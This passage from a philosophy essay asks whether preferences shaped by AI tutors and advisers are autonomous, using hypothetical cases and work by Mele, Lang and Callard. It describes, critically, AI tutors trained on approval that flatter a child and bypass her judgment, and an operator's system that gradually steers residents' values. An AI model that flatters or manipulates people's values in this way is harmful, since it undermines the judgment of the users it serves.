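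Mele's theory gives a more useful answer. A child's capacity for judgment can't be bypassed before it exists, so his condition exempts the earliest years, whether a parent or a machine does the teaching. The exemption shrinks as the child grows up. Ines can't assess much of what she hears about how a town should work when she is four, but she can assess a good deal of it by fourteen, so a tutor that leads her to conclusions by flattery at that age is bypassing her judgment. Parents often notice this change because teenagers argue with them. A tutor that adapts smoothly to each age may give her less to argue with, and could go on using methods suited to a small child.

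The tutor's training objective matters too. Training a tutor on its pupils' ratings rewards it for pleasing Ines, and perhaps for making her easier to please, while a tutor trained to raise her exam results may do things that annoy her. Parents also like to please their children, but they still enforce bedtimes and other rules that the children dislike.

Children also usually hear from several adults who disagree, such as a grandmother who thinks the parents are too strict or a teacher who votes for a party the parents dislike. If the same system runs the tutor, plans the school's lessons and answers the parents' questions about child-rearing, Ines hears less disagreement than she would from the same number of independent sources. Governments already set national curricula, but a parent can read a curriculum and complain about it. A parent would find it much harder to read everything that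 a tutor has said to a child over twelve years.

In *Does indoctrination still matter*, Hand (2025) defends the usual view that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching, and rejects the claims that it is impossible, unavoidable or desirable. His view counts against the objection that every upbringing is indoctrination of some sort, so there's no reason to single out Ines's. If he is right, we can ask of an AI tutor what we would ask of a human teacher, whether it gave Ines reasons once she could understand them.

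So Ines's early years with the tutor could well be ordinary in the sense these theories require, but her later years might not be. Conversational AI tutors are too new for anyone to have followed a child from first lessons into adulthood, so we don't know how much this matters in practice.

### Requiring only that people can still criticise

A procedural theorist could say that it doesn't matter where Ines's standards came from as long as she can still criticise them. Harvey Siegel, whom Abdullayeva discusses, thinks that children who acquire a habit of rational evaluation can use it to assess their other habits, including the habit of evaluation itself. Weimer similarly requires that a person be disposed to review her values when disturbing evidence turns up.

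This does supply a verdict. Ines's preference is her own if she can examine it and drop it when it fails. But criticising a preference requires standards. In the calculation, Mara's ability to criticise is intact in every year. She compares $w$ with $s$ and adjusts it, as a reasonable person should, and by reasoning this way she moves from 0.8 down to 0.28. The verdict is therefore most lenient in the cases that prompted the worry.

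Abdullayeva objects with the example of John Stuart Mill, whose father and Jeremy Bentham trained him from early childhood to analyse everything. As a young man he became depressed and came to feel that this habit was alien to him. Abdullayeva concludes that adults can instil a habit of criticism as inauthentically as any other. But Mill's misery led him to notice that something was wrong, and he later returned to utilitarianism on the basis of his own experience. Ines has the same critical ability but is happy, so she has much less reason to apply it to the budget.

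### Requiring contact with other people and other sources

If Mara and Ines can't rely on their own standards, they could compare them with other people's. Abdullayeva mentions Meira Levinson's proposal for "detached" schools, which would limit how much parents and society influence a child. For Ines, a similar option might be a school that didn't use the town's system, or a summer in a town that still holds meetings.

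Suppose we add Mara's sister, who still loves the meetings, to the calculation. Each year she moves $s$ a tenth of the way to 0.8, while the system moves it a tenth of the way to 0.2. Then $s$ falls to about 0.5 and stays there, and $w$ follows it. Mara ends up much more attached to having a say than she would without her sister. But 0.5 is only the result of two influences pulling her in opposite directions, and nothing in the arithmetic makes it her own view and 0.2 the system's.

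Contact therefore helps people judge under better conditions, but it doesn't settle whether their preferences are autonomous. If Ines spent a summer watching the other town argue about its swimming pool and still preferred the system when she came home, we would have better grounds for taking her preference at face value. If she came home wanting a say, we could ask whether her hosts had merely influenced her in turn.

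Requiring contact with other sources for authenticity would also be too strict. Many people in remote villages grew up among neighbours who all agreed, and it would be odd to say that none of their values were their own. It makes more sense to require contact when someone has a particular reason to doubt a source, such as an operator who profits from residents' contentment. The other sources also have to be independent, which a newspaper, a teacher and a friend are not if they all asked the same system what to think.

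### Advisers that point out conflicts among a person's values

Lang thinks an AI adviser could itself help. The adviser he imagines would model both who its user is now and who she wants to become, and its advice would aim to help her become that person. For example, if she wants to be a vegetarian but keeps giving in, it would remind her of her goal when a generous host offers her meat.

This raises what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. When the user says that she no longer cares about eating meat, the adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to her old values, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she says now. She can never really change her mind if it always drops anchor, but if it always chases the horizon, it helps her excuse every lapse. An adviser that dropped anchor would keep urging Mara to want the meetings back even in ARGUED, while one that chased the horizon would behave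 much like the system in DRIFT.

Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which adviser and user must each give reasons. The adviser points out discrepancies between what the user says she values, what she hopes to value and how she behaves, and it doesn't update its picture of her values until she has explained why they changed. It requires a fuller explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If she says a value has become too demanding, it might ask whether she ever found it demanding before and lived up to it anyway. That would be a good question for Mara, who may have decided that having a say is worthless because the meetings tired her out.

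However, a gradual shift could escape this scrutiny. In the calculation, $s$ never falls by more than 0.06 in a year, so an adviser that compared each year only with the one before might never ask Mara for much of an explanation. To detect the shift, it would have to keep her early answers and compare her later ones with them. After 20 years, it could then tell her that her standard had fallen from 0.8 to 0.27 and ask why.

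More surprisingly, an honest adviser could speed up the shift. In every year of the calculation, Mara cares slightly more about having a say than she thinks she should, so an adviser trying to bring her closer to the person she wants to be would help her care less. It would be helping her live by her own standard, without flattery or deception, but another system had already lowered that standard.

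Suppose the adviser asks Mara to explain the whole change. She can truthfully say that she used to care and no longer does. Lang would normally take this as a sign that her values have changed, whereas "I never cared" would suggest that the adviser had misunderstood her. He asks the user to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. In STEERED her values have changed, because the operator's system changed them. To address the danger that an adviser will determine a user's values, Lang suggests a cautious style by default and lets users choose how strongly their adviser may influence them, but Mara would make that choice using the standards she has now.

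Lang says that co-reasoning requires the adviser to have a theory of which value changes are legitimate. The adviser can therefore help someone apply a theory of autonomy, but it can't replace one. It improves the conditions for reaching a verdict, but only if its developers have already decided what counts as a good reason for changing one's mind.

An adviser could help Ines in a more modest way by looking for conflicts among the values she already has. Suppose she was furious when her employer changed her shifts without asking. The adviser could ask why she minds having no say at work but not in her town. She might answer that her shifts affect her every day and that the system is better at budgets than her boss is at rotas. Or she might find that she has no answer. Either way, the adviser would be appealing to her own standard rather than one it had introduced. This works only if the system's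 influence left some conflict among her values.

Lang takes much of his theory of value change from the philosopher Agnes Callard. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a dilemma. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already valued. If they don't, she has changed, but not through her own agency. Callard answers that what a person does now can depend on values she is still acquiring. As Lang explains her view, someone learning to love music acts for the sake of a value that she can't fully see yet, and teachers can help her but can't do the learning for her.

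This gives at least a partial verdict. If someone worked towards her new values, the change was her own doing. Mara never set out to care less about having a say, so this can't show that her preference is her own, but it doesn't show the opposite either, because people change in many ways without trying to. Ines could try to learn what her mother once saw in the meetings. She might go to another town's meetings for a winter without yet seeing the point of them, because she suspects that she is missing something. If she came to want a say, the new preference would be partly her own work, although her upbringing had given her no such standard. But she would first have to suspect that she was missing something, and an adviser trained on her approval would have little incentive to suggest it.
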